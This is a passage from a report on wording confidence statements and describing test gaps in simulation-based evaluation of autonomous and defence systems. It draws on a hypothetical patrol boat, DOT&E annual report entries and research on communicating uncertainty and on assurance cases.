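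For the patrol boat, physics could reasonably support a prediction of how radar waves scatter from a rougher sea. No comparable law predicts which label a neural network will give to a dinghy half hidden by a wave, so the team would still need photographs from heavy seas for the identification software. DoD allows a team to validate the parts separately, provided that it also checks the connections between them. For example, the team could mount the boat's radar on a pier for a winter while the boat stayed in harbour.

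The manual suggests using a Fermi estimate, a calculation from "rough but educated guesses". Suppose an engineer guesses that a heavy sea hides a dinghy from a boat's radar half of the time, and that the boat drops a contact after four missed sweeps in a row. The chance of missing the dinghy on any particular four sweeps in a row would be 1/16, or about 6 percent, if the sweeps were independent, but close to 50 percent if one long trough could hide it for all four.

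A range of 6 to 50 percent is too wide to be a good prediction, but it is a useful check. If the simulated boat missed four sweeps in a row only 0.1 percent of the time, either the simulator or the engineer would be badly wrong, and the team should find out which. DoD also proposes comparing the simulation with the rough estimate to quantify the simulation's uncertainty, but this shows only how far two unvalidated figures disagree. If the engineer and the developers share a mistaken idea about waves, the figures may match closely and both be wrong. A report can include a Fermi estimate if it labels the figure as a guess and shows the reasoning, but it should not present the result as a confidence bound.

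### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is piloted, but its operational test also depended on simulation for scenarios that live testing could not supply. The test team flew many missions on open-air ranges, where radar signal emulators represented an enemy's ground-based air defences. The ranges did not have the latest threat systems, or enough of them to create a dense, layered defence. The test plan therefore required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Naval Air Station Patuxent River, which combines a model of the F-35 with models of the battlespace, weapons and threats. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2022, these trials made up 42 percent of the required mission trials. Eleven covered defence against aircraft, 22 defence against cruise missiles, and 31 covered combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

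An earlier DOT&E report explained that the team validated the JSE by comparing its components, and then the whole system, with flight-test data. Validation took much longer than planned, and according to DOT&E, the JSE was more than three years late by 2020. In October 2022, the accreditation authority rated 74 percent of the component validation packages as likely to pass, while the team was checking whether the models interacted correctly.

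Flight tests could show whether the simulated F-35 behaved like the real one, but they could not include the dense defences that had made the JSE necessary. The accuracy of the threat models presumably depended largely on intelligence, and the way everything interacted in a crowded simulated battle was extrapolated from validated parts.

The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023. The JSE still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, affecting areas including the aircraft model, the battlespace and the threat models. DOT&E assessed the measures for handling them, decided that the testing would be adequate and let the trials proceed. The team flew all 64 trials that month, finishing on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency. DOT&E's *Director's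 Introduction* to the fiscal 2024 annual report concluded that the JSE had "enabled adequate testing of the F-35" in scenarios that the team could not have completed in the open air.

A simulation with 65 known deficiencies can still support an adequate test if the deficiencies do not affect the questions being tested or if the analysts can allow for them. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was true here. The 2023 article names the areas with deficiencies but does not explain how each one affected the trials. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024 notes that the results on effectiveness are in a classified report from February 2024, which supported the decision to begin full-rate production in March 2024. The public record therefore shows that DOT&E considered the JSE good enough, but not how large its errors might have been.

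The accreditation did not carry over to newer versions of the aircraft. The next round of trials needs an updated F-35 model, which must itself be validated. In fiscal 2024 the programme expected to accredit it in fiscal 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* put formal accreditation in early fiscal 2027, and accreditation at both Patuxent River and a second site in Nevada in the last quarter of that year. The programme planned to deliver a first version of the updated model before accreditation, after limited checks that the changes had not broken anything, but results from that version could not yet count in an operational test. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one further aircraft model after the following year's release.

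### What the patrol boat's testers may claim

The claims the report can make about a set of conditions depend on two separate questions, whether testers searched those conditions and whether live data validate the simulator there. In the table, "searched" includes the adaptive runs and the random encounters.

| | Live data validate the simulator | No live data validate the simulator |
|---|---|---|
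| **Searched** | *Calm and slight seas in clear weather or haze.* An upper bound on the failure rate that allows for the measured simulator error | *Fog and moderate seas.* How the simulated boat performed, but no failure rate for the real one |
| **Not searched** | *Two craft approaching together, if sea trials included them.* The results of the sea trials and their number, but no claim that the testers looked for rare failures | *Heavy seas and GPS jamming.* No claim about performance; an entry in the gap inventory |

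The results for fog and moderate seas are the easiest to overstate because there may be thousands of them, but they are still useful. McGinnity describes a Navy torpedo simulator whose predictive accuracy is limited because it cannot fully reproduce ocean conditions. But testers can use it to work out which factors matter most and where the risks lie, and then plan their expensive shots in real water around them. The patrol boat's team could treat each simulated failure in fog as a reason for a sea trial. A long run of simulated successes in fog would be much weaker evidence, because simulated fog that was too thin would produce the same result.

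The simulator has already matched the sea trials for two craft approaching together, so the testers can add that case to the tested domain and run it thousands of times. More simulated runs in fog would not help until somebody takes measurements in fog. Heavy seas and jamming need new models, live data and then a search, unless the Navy relies on live trials alone.

The choice of category can greatly change the overall result. Suppose calm and slight seas in clear weather or haze account for 60 percent of expected encounters, fog and moderate seas for 25 percent, and conditions outside the tested domain for 15 percent. If the Navy trusts the simulator throughout the tested domain, the worst case for new failures is still about 15 percent of encounters, as calculated earlier. If it trusts the simulator only where live data support it, the worst case is about 40 percent. The second figure assumes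 the boat always fails in fog and moderate seas, and the testers need evidence from outside the simulator to justify a lower one. The report should give both figures, because the difference shows how much the result depends on trusting the simulator where live data don't support it.

A software update can move conditions out of the validated category. If the Navy installs a new build of the sensor software, the measurements of waves and radar echoes remain valid, but the 25 sea trials measured only the old build's detection range for a dinghy. The team cannot claim a validated detection range, even in a slight sea, until it repeats enough of those trials with the new build.

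## Wording the confidence statement

The patrol boat's testers now know how many failures they saw, which conditions they left out and where sea trials support the simulator. The decision authority may read only one paragraph about this, so the testers need to word it carefully.

### What a completeness claim must contain

A defensible completeness claim has six parts. Readers have to guess any part the drafter leaves out, and the last column shows how they might guess wrong.

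| Part | For the patrol boat | What readers may assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Ten factors at three levels each, no GPS jamming, one software build | The claim applies to any harbour, weather and software |
| Failure regions ruled out | Unlisted regions that account for more than 0.15 percent of simulated encounters | The tests ruled out every failure |
| Confidence level | 95 percent | The bound is certain |
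| Sampling method | 2,000 independent encounters drawn at random from the mission profile | All 10,000 runs support the bound |
| Assumptions | The scoring rule recognizes every failure; the mission profile matches real use | The bound depends on nothing else |
| What lies outside the claim | Heavy seas, jamming, in-between visibility, later software builds | The boat did well in these conditions too |

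The testers can also state how many conditions define the regions they ruled out. Suppose they make the 2,000 equally weighted runs suggested earlier for measuring coverage, and the log shows that every combination of four conditions occurred in at least one successful run, apart from those that contain a known failure. They can then write, "Apart from the failures in Annex A, no combination of four or fewer listed conditions always makes the simulated boat fail." This claim needs no confidence level, because anyone can check it against the log. The word "always" is necessary because a combination that makes the boat fail half the time could still have produced a success. Neither kind of claim rules out the mislabelled dinghy, which requires five conditions and occurs in only one encounter in 30,000.

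### What "95 percent confidence" means

The confidence level describes how often the method would mislead people. Suppose the Navy runs 2,000 random encounters on each of 100 designs whose true rate of new failures is 0.2 percent. About two designs would pass by luck, with no new failures. Their reports would give an upper bound of 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, and both would be wrong. If all 100 designs had a true rate of 0.01 percent, about 82 would pass, and all of their reports would be right. The chance that a particular report is right therefore depends on how good the designs were before testing, which the 95 percent does not measure.

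The claim, made with 95 percent confidence, is that at least 99.85 percent of simulated encounters are free of new failures. It does not limit how many failure regions remain. A hurried reader could also take the 95 percent as the boat's success rate or as the share of failure regions the testers found. The remaining 5 percent does not allow for false assumptions, such as an error in the simulated fog.

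The bound depends on the confidence level, which testers choose. The same 2,000 clean encounters support a bound of 0.23 percent at 99 percent confidence and 0.035 percent at 50 percent confidence. An agency that chose 50 percent after seeing the results could make the boat look about four times as reliable as it would at 95 percent. The test plan should fix the level in advance.

### Three statements about the same tests

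The shortest version, "No further failure modes exist," is an overclaim because no finite number of random encounters could show it. The test found no new failures, but that result is consistent with a new failure in one encounter in 670, or about one a month if the harbour has 20 encounters a night. A commander who believed the overclaim might reasonably cut the watch ashore, and then nobody would notice when the boat lost a contact.

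A cautious statement such as "Not all conditions could be tested" is too vague to guide a decision. It would be true after ten runs or ten million, and whether the untested conditions made up 1 percent of expected use or 40 percent. Later events cannot prove it wrong, so it protects its author better than it protects the crew. The decision authority cannot tell from it whether to pay for jamming trials, keep the boat in port in rough seas, or field it without restrictions.

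*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that expert knowledge can have negative value if it creates unwarranted confidence, or if it is stated so hesitantly that other people's overstated claims displace it. The second is a danger in an acquisition programme, where a vague caveat from the testers may compete with a confident brochure from the contractor.

A usable statement for the patrol boat might read as follows. The figures come from the earlier sections, except for a few invented details.

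> *The tests support a failure rate for about 60 percent of the encounters we expect in this harbour. They do not support one for the other 40 percent.*
>
> *We drew 2,000 simulated encounters at random from the mission profile and ran them on software build 7. None produced a failure outside the regions listed in Annex A. With 95 percent confidence, such failures occur in at most 0.15 percent of simulated encounters within the tested domain. The listed failures add about 0.05 percent. We replaced 60 further encounters because the simulator crashed in dense traffic.*
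>
> *Sea trials support the simulator in calm and slight seas, in clear weather or haze. They also showed that it overstates the range at which the boat detects a dinghy, by up to 142 metres. About 1,400 of the encounters were in these conditions. With the range corrected, 8 of them produced a new failure. With 95 percent confidence, new failures occur there in at most 1.1 percent of encounters.*
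>
> *We simulated fog and moderate seas (25 percent of expected encounters) but have no live data for them. We did not test GPS jamming, seas above moderate or visibility between haze and fog (15 percent). If the boat failed whenever it met an untested condition, new failures could occur in about 15 percent of encounters. If it also failed in fog and moderate seas, the figure would be just over 40 percent. During continuous jamming it could be 100 percent.*
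>
> *These figures assume that the encounters were independent, that the mission profile is right and that our scoring rule recognized every failure. The 1.1 percent also assumes that the simulator has no other error that hides failures, and that the range error is no larger for other craft or in haze. No figure applies to later software builds.*

The first paragraph is the most likely to reach a briefing slide, so it includes the bad news. The 1.1 percent figure combines two uncertain quantities, the range error and the failure rate. To keep 95 percent confidence in the result, the testers calculated each at 97.5 percent confidence, as they did earlier when combining simulated encounters with sea trials.

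The statement has about 300 words, and some officials will want fewer. A drafter can move the assumptions to a footnote or the sampling details to an annex. The exclusions and their shares of expected use should stay in the main text, because they change the overall result far more than anything else in the statement.

### Recording the doubts that remain

An assurance case can include the reasons for doubt that don't fit in a one-paragraph confidence statement. When it concerns safety, it is called a safety case. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, recommend splitting a safety case into a safety argument, which explains how the design and the evidence reduce each hazard, and a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. Engineers who mix the two tend to produce a long, rambling document in which reviewers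 can easily miss the weak points.

Hawkins and Kelly's team define an assurance deficit as any knowledge gap that prevents total confidence. Test results can have many such gaps. The testers may have chosen poor test cases, departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version of the software, or a file may have become corrupted before anyone analysed it. To find the deficits, the engineers go through the safety argument and stop wherever it asserts something without proof. The assertions are of three types, and the patrol boat's argument has examples of each:

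- **Inference:** if the boat handles every listed hazard, it is safe enough to patrol.
- **Context:** the table of 12 factors is the right list for this harbour.
- **Evidence:** 2,000 random encounters are enough to support the bound.

One of the paper's diagrams shows why context needs checking. It includes the assumption that "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", which is a very strong completeness claim.

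The engineers may accept a deficit if they can show that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the argument hardly depends on the point. The deficit left by the 60 crashed encounters meets neither condition. The simulator crashed in dense traffic, which is also hard for the boat, so the missing results could well have included failures. If the boat had failed in all 60, the upper bound would have been about 3.6 percent instead of 0.15 percent. The team should therefore repair the simulator and repeat those encounters.

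Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit. For fog, the Navy could change the design by adding a thermal camera, or change the operation by keeping the boat in port on foggy nights. It could also add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as records from a similar boat, or strengthen the existing evidence by validating the simulator in fog. Restricting operations may be quickest, but the decision authority can do this only if the report names fog. Removing every deficit is rarely possible, so the effort spent on each should reflect its risk.

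The team should also check whether separate lines of evidence share a deficit. The adaptive search and the random encounters test the boat in different ways but use the same simulator and scoring rule, so a mistake in the simulator or the rule could hide the same failure from all 10,000 runs. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers makes the related point that no test method can support a comprehensive assurance argument by itself.

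Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter approach called *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen ordinary assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Engineers must search systematically for defeaters, which are doubts about the case, and may write a whole counter-case against their own system. This search is meant to reduce confirmation bias (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the approach to advanced AI models, a claim counts as unsupported if a doubt raised against it stands up to investigation.

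The same paper describes four kinds of doubt that remain even after a thorough search. The examples here are from the patrol boat.

| Residual doubt | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the reasoning is logically coherent | Success in haze and in fog does not entail success at every density between them |
| Evidential | Whether the evidence is good enough | Only 25 sea trials measured the detection range |
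| Interior | A valid step that is unsound in this context | The argument works for one approaching craft, but two may come together |
| Contextual | Outside conditions that the developer cannot control | An enemy learns that the boat is weak in fog |

Engineers can manage some contextual doubts by monitoring the system in service. For instance, the Navy could log the weather at each encounter and compare these records with the mission profile every month.

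Neither method protects against engineers who don't want to find problems. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. It proposes a better process, in which engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. A list of deficits compiled the week before the fielding decision would probably contain only those the team had already decided to accept.

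### Whether to put a number on the whole argument

The 95 percent in the model statement comes from random sampling. Some engineers want to calculate one confidence figure for the whole argument, including the simulator and the scoring rule. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) argue that deciding whether confidence is justified requires a way to measure it and carry it through the argument. Engineers commonly use probability theory and Bayesian networks for this, calculating how belief in one statement affects belief in others.

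Critics call such a figure spurious, and the patrol boat example suggests they are largely right. Suppose an expert is 95 percent sure that the encounters were independent, 90 percent sure of the scoring rule, 80 percent sure of the simulator and 90 percent sure of the mission profile. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all four assumptions hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 62 percent. If they are related in an unknown way, the probability could be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent.

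The figure also depends on how finely the drafter divides the argument. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the scoring rule as a whole might be 98 percent sure of each of ten separate parts, which multiply to only 82 percent. The calculation also does not account for omissions that nobody has noticed, such as two craft approaching together.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in an assurance case cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They first ask whether the argument is sound, yes or no, and then consider the search for defeaters and the residual doubts separately. Hawkins and Kelly's team think confidence can in principle be quantified, but say that engineers must first reason in words about the sources of uncertainty unless the evidence is purely statistical.

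The objection is much weaker against the 0.15 percent bound, because a sceptic can check how the testers drew the sample and repeat the arithmetic. The objection also doesn't justify avoiding numbers for the assumptions, because testers can calculate how much the result would change if an assumption were false without guessing how likely that is. As calculated earlier, a scoring rule that recognized only half of the failures would double the bound to 0.3 percent. A decision authority can see that this matters far less than the 15 percent of encounters in untested conditions.

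### How readers take words and numbers

Drafters who distrust numbers often use words such as "unlikely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, notes that one reader may take "likely" to mean at least a 50 percent chance and another at least 75 percent. Official definitions also differ between the US intelligence scale and the scales in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

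| Term | US intelligence | NATO | Climate panel (IPCC) | European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| Very likely (NATO: "highly likely") | 80–95% | Over 90% | 90–100% | 90–95% |

Much of the experimental evidence on how readers interpret probability terms comes from climate reports. According to Dialogue Earth, David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The volunteers' interpretations of the terms often differed from the panel's definitions. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving people the table of definitions helped only slightly. Readers tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

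*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, describes how the team then repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, but the vast majority of participants put it at around 70 percent, according to Fordham University. Printing the numbers next to the words brought interpretations closer to the panel's definitions, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the rate of interpretations that matched. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let authors narrow the range where the data allow it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

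For the patrol boat, "New failures are very unlikely" would have the further problem of not giving a time period. At the upper bound of 0.15 percent, a new failure is very unlikely in the next encounter but almost certain within a year.

Testers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make officials distrust the whole report. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

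Compared with the estimate alone, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. Across the four online experiments, the average reductions were 0.55 for the vague sentence and 0.15 for the range. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 with the vague sentence and hardly changed with the range. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people notice any uncertainty.

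*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found the same pattern with smaller effects. It surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding the range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

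These results favour the usable statement over the empty caveat, but they have limits. The vague sentences did not give the size of the uncertainty, so the experiments do not show that a precise statement in words would do as badly. The participants were members of the public, who may react differently from officials who regularly read test reports. The researchers also measured only trust, whereas a decision authority needs to trust a figure only as far as the evidence supports it, and a reader who trusted the 0.15 percent bound in heavy seas would have been misled.

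In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who saw a range four times as wide as others did not perceive the number as significantly more uncertain. The researchers suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without context. Officials may likewise fail to see how much worse a 15 percent failure rate is than a 0.15 percent rate unless the report converts both into something familiar. At 20 encounters a night, 15 percent is three failures a night, and 0.15 percent is about one a month.

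Kerr and colleagues also distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. The bound on the failure rate expresses direct uncertainty, while the lack of live data for fog is a source of indirect uncertainty. They tested only direct uncertainty, so their experiments give little guidance on how officials would react to a list of named exclusions.

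### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies write for some of the same officials and have argued about this problem for decades. Their current rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. For likelihood, analysts choose from seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Confidence may depend on the quality and quantity of the sources and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

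The directive does not apply to test reports, and its scale would not suit them. The upper bound of 0.15 percent and a rate of one in a million both fall below the scale's lowest band, although the Navy might accept the first rate for a lost contact and only the second for a collision with a ferry. The directive's rule about separate sentences also needs adapting. "At most 0.15 percent" is meaningless without "95 percent confidence", so those two figures have to stay together. But an official who has just read an intelligence assessment may take "95 percent confidence" to mean that the testers are highly confident in their evidence. The report should therefore give its view of the evidence in a separate sentence: "We have low confidence that this bound applies to the real boat in fog, because we have no live data for fog."

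Other rules in the directive are easier to apply to simulation reports. Analysts must put the main message first, explain what causes the uncertainty, and state the assumptions that fill important gaps and what would follow if they are wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgement. For the patrol boat, one indicator might be a sea trial in fog in which the boat loses a contact it kept in the simulator.

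Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion. A 2019 critique from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI approved for release in 2024, found that the original 2007 directive had left confidence levels undefined. Agencies mostly agreed on the terms "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria for choosing between them. Senior readers were puzzled when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence, so the 2015 version prohibited combining them, but disagreements continued. The critique gives an example that follows the rule and still makes no sense, in which analysts judge an invasion almost certain and then, in a second sentence, state low confidence in that judgement.

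Using numbers has not solved the problem either. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to judgements in two of its major product lines in 1976. The agency also used letters to grade its confidence in the sources, but later dropped the experiment. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organizations still prefer words, partly to avoid an "illusion of rigor".

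A test agency can avoid part of this trouble by defining its confidence levels in the report. It might use "high" where live data validate the simulator in the same conditions, "moderate" where the data come only from similar conditions and a well-established physical law connects the two, and "low" everywhere else. Under these definitions, the testers could not use "moderate" for the boat's identification of craft in fog, because no physical law predicts how its neural network will classify them. The National Intelligence University suggests that clearer criteria might reduce the tendency to label most judgements "moderate".

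## How official reports word their gaps

DOT&E's annual report to Congress contains entries of a few pages on individual programmes. Most entries have a section on test adequacy and end with recommendations, so a drafter can use them to learn how experienced testers describe what they left out. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to 30 September 2025.

In that year, DOT&E judged the testing behind 26 evaluations and rated 16 of the tests adequate, six partially adequate and four not adequate. Its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists 18 adequate, four partially adequate and six not adequate out of 28, and the differences are too small to show a trend. "Inadequate M&S" (modelling and simulation) is among the listed causes of poor ratings for 2025 but not for 2024, though DOT&E doesn't say how many tests each cause affected. The ratings apply to the tests, not the weapons,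 and an adequate test can still leave out important conditions.

The six entries compared here concern systems that are uncrewed or depend heavily on simulation. They are a small selection, so the comparison does not describe the annual report as a whole.

### When the tested version is not the fielded one

The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed tanker aircraft that will refuel Navy fighters from an aircraft carrier. The Navy had planned an operational assessment, including the first sea trials, before the Milestone C production decision. After production delays, it changed the criteria in December 2022 to accept data from a prototype that Boeing had owned, operated and paid for.

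DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* for fiscal 2025 explains why those data were inadequate. The prototype differed from the Navy's aircraft in its internal structures, fuel system, communications and network architecture. It also flew with a Boeing ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one planned for the fleet. The section on test adequacy begins, "DOT&E has not approved any operational test plans for MQ-25." It then states that an adequate assessment needs flights from a carrier and aircraft that represent the operational design.

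The 2024 entry, DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, had the same opening sentence on adequacy but gave more detail about the prototype. The prototype had refuelled other aircraft in flight and taxied on a carrier's deck, but its demonstration at sea included no flying. The 2025 entry left out how far the prototype had got. Its recommendation was an improvement, however, because DOT&E asked the Navy to complete the assessment itself before the aircraft enters service, where in 2024 it had asked only for an updated test plan.

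The MQ-4C Triton is a large surveillance drone that takes images and intercepts signals. Faults in its signals equipment prevented the initial operational test the Navy had planned for January 2023. The Navy declared the Triton operational in July 2023 and has since fielded five more versions. DOT&E lists all five and states that the Navy has done no operational testing of their effectiveness or suitability.

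DOT&E writes that the Triton's effectiveness in its main signals missions "remains unknown". For imaging, it has some evidence that an earlier version performed about as well as its predecessor, but it does not assume that later versions perform equally well and states that any effects of the changes "are not known". The patrol boat's testers could treat software updates the same way. Listing the version numbers also lets a commander check whether a given Triton is one of the untested versions.

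### When simulation does not fill the gap

The Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC) is a ground launcher that defends fixed sites against air attack. For an operational demonstration between July and November 2024, the Army planned to supplement a few live missile firings with many simulated engagements. But nobody had accredited the missile simulation before the test, and in most engagements it failed to simulate the missile's flight at all.

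DOT&E therefore did not analyse performance in the simulated phase, and its evidence on effectiveness was "limited to the two live missile flight tests". The Army had also cancelled a flight test against several targets, and it completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reload vehicles were unreliable. DOT&E recommended testing live against multiple threats under cyber and electronic attack, and accrediting the simulations before the next operational test. The Army had already deployed prototypes to South Korea.

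DOT&E described a similar problem with an Army radar more precisely, so a decision-maker can see which two questions remain open. It found that the accreditation of the radar's simulation was not valid for the test, so the test gave no insight into how well the radar works against tactical ballistic missiles or whether it would survive missiles that home in on radars.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) uses its own sensors to find and identify a target ship after launch. In the 2025 entry, DOT&E reports that live firings had taken place under "benign environmental and threat conditions thus far", and that simulations had included more realistic conditions. Readers can infer from "benign" that the firings were easy, but not whether they lacked rough seas, jamming, decoys or all three.

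The previous year's entry, DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, contains the same sentence about benign conditions. In March 2025, however, the Navy fired seven missiles at a moving target in a scenario that DOT&E considered more stressing than earlier ones. Readers cannot tell whether the conditions were still benign in some respects or DOT&E carried the sentence over without revising it.

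The explanation of a failed warhead test also became shorter. In 2024 DOT&E attributed the missing data from a July firing to "test instrumentation issues". In 2025 it wrote only that "the required data were not collected". A reader who knows that the instruments failed can ask whether anyone has fixed them. DOT&E did usefully add in 2025 that without data from another warhead test, the Navy would have difficulty validating its simulations of the missile's lethality.

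The later report also dropped a sentence from 2024, in which DOT&E wrote that the missile could hit its target "under the benign conditions used during the integrated flight test". That sentence included both the success and its limit, so anyone who quoted the success would probably quote the limit too.

### When the ranges limit the verdict

The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (NGJ-MB) is a pair of pods that a crewed Navy aircraft carries to jam enemy radars and communications. DOT&E judged the pods' initial operational test adequate to assess effectiveness "against the threats used in the test, given the available range resources". The open-air ranges could not reproduce a sufficiently complex electromagnetic environment or the most advanced adversary systems, so DOT&E supplemented the live results with the programme's simulation data. It concluded the new pods were at least as effective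 as the old ones against the threats on the range.

The first half of the quoted phrase usefully limits the verdict to what the testers saw. The second half is more troubling because, if "adequate" depends on the resources available, a test can earn that rating while leaving out the enemy systems that matter most. DOT&E disclosed this shortfall, but people who read only "testing adequate" on a briefing slide would not learn of it. The entry also does not explain how much the simulation data influenced the verdict or how closely those data matched live results.

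The Missile Defense System connects radars, satellites and interceptors across several services. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2025 states that the system has shown it can defend the homeland against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". These limits are part of the finding, so an official who repeats it has to repeat them too. However, "a small number" could mean two missiles or ten.

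For the ship-based part of the system, DOT&E writes that flight tests and simulations "have not addressed all expected threat types, threat features, and raid sizes". It also lists missing conditions for the whole system, including electronic attack, debris from interceptions, and engagements involving several parts of the system at once. One reason for the gaps is that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than for operational realism. DOT&E made nine recommendations to the agency and marked seven as repeats from earlier annual reports.

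### Five questions for each entry

The table uses the same five questions for each entry. A number counts only if it measures the gap, so the share of planned trials that did not take place counts, but the number of tests completed does not.

| System | Did DOT&E name the untested conditions? | Did it give the reason? | Did it explain the effect on the conclusion? | Did it attach a number? | Did it recommend a test? |
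|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-25 | Yes: carrier flights with a representative aircraft | Yes: production delays | Yes: no verdict yet | No | Yes |
| Triton | Yes: signals missions and five fielded versions | Partly: equipment faults, but not why the Navy fielded untested versions | Yes: effectiveness unknown | No | Yes |
| IFPC | Yes: multiple threats, cyber and electronic attack | Partly: no reason for the cancelled flight test | Yes: only two flights count | Yes: 30 of 52 reloads not completed | Yes |
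| LRASM | Partly: "benign" leaves out the details | Partly: hard to reproduce on a range | Partly: explained for the warhead only | No | Partly: a warhead test, but no specific harsher conditions |
| NGJ-MB | Yes, in general terms | Yes: range limits | Yes: verdict restricted to tested threats | No | Partly: "explore options" for harder threats |
| Missile Defense System | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

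In these six entries, DOT&E usually names the gap and recommends a way to close it, but it quantifies a gap only in the IFPC entry. That figure is for reloading the launcher, so it can't be used to estimate how often the missile would miss. None of the six entries includes an estimate of how much expected use falls in untested conditions, or an upper bound on the failure rate.

Some of the "yes" answers about the conclusion are also weak. The MQ-25 entry states that "insufficient data" are available for a verdict but does not explain what might happen to a pilot who needs fuel. DOT&E was more helpful about Dark Eagle, a joint Army and Navy hypersonic missile. Early tests had no representative targets, so they did not directly validate the missile's lethal effects. DOT&E warned that commanders who rely on the resulting planning tools might have to fire too many missiles or might fail to achieve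 their objectives. The War Zone's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile* had already reported this doubt from an earlier annual report.

Air Launched Effects, the programme most relevant to autonomy, is missing from the table because its entry has no section on test adequacy. It was an Army programme for small drones that launch from aircraft and can work as a swarm. The Army cancelled an operational demonstration planned for 2024 because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the Army moved the programme to a fast route for urgent needs, and DOT&E removed it from oversight.

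The entry still describes the swarm in the present tense, stating that the drones "can self-optimize to redistribute tasks upon loss or gain of a team member". This appears to describe the intended design, because the entry reports no operational test of the ability. "The Army intends the drones to redistribute tasks" would have been clearer.

### Numbers for risk and evidence for simulations

DOT&E does want testers to quantify risk. In the introduction to its 2025 annual report, Carroll Quade, who was performing the Director's duties, supported designed experiments and rigorous statistics, writing that they help testers justify a verdict on adequacy and quantify risk when resources are short. The report's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* adds that quantifying the risk of AI-enabled systems requires more staff with expertise in software integration and data analytics.

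Practice can fall well short of this, as it did in one Army missile programme. When DOT&E approved the programme's test plan in August 2025, it asked the Army to pay for more missiles to "increase the confidence and likelihood" that the number tested would be adequate. The caveat included neither the number of extra missiles nor the confidence level. The formula for tests without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 26 percent after ten successful firings and about 14 percent after 20, both at 95 percent confidence. An official could use those figures to decide whether ten more missiles were worth the money.

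DOT&E is firmer about simulations. Quade called live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and accepted that simulation can help, but only if testers rigorously and continuously validate it. He wanted them to use statistical methods to compare its predictions with physical tests. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one test and evaluation master plan (the document that sets a programme's overall test strategy) because there were not enough resources to verify, validate and accredit the simulations. Rejecting a plan is a stronger response than approving it and later listing the unvalidated simulation as a limitation, because the programme can still find the resources before the test.

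### One test or the whole test infrastructure

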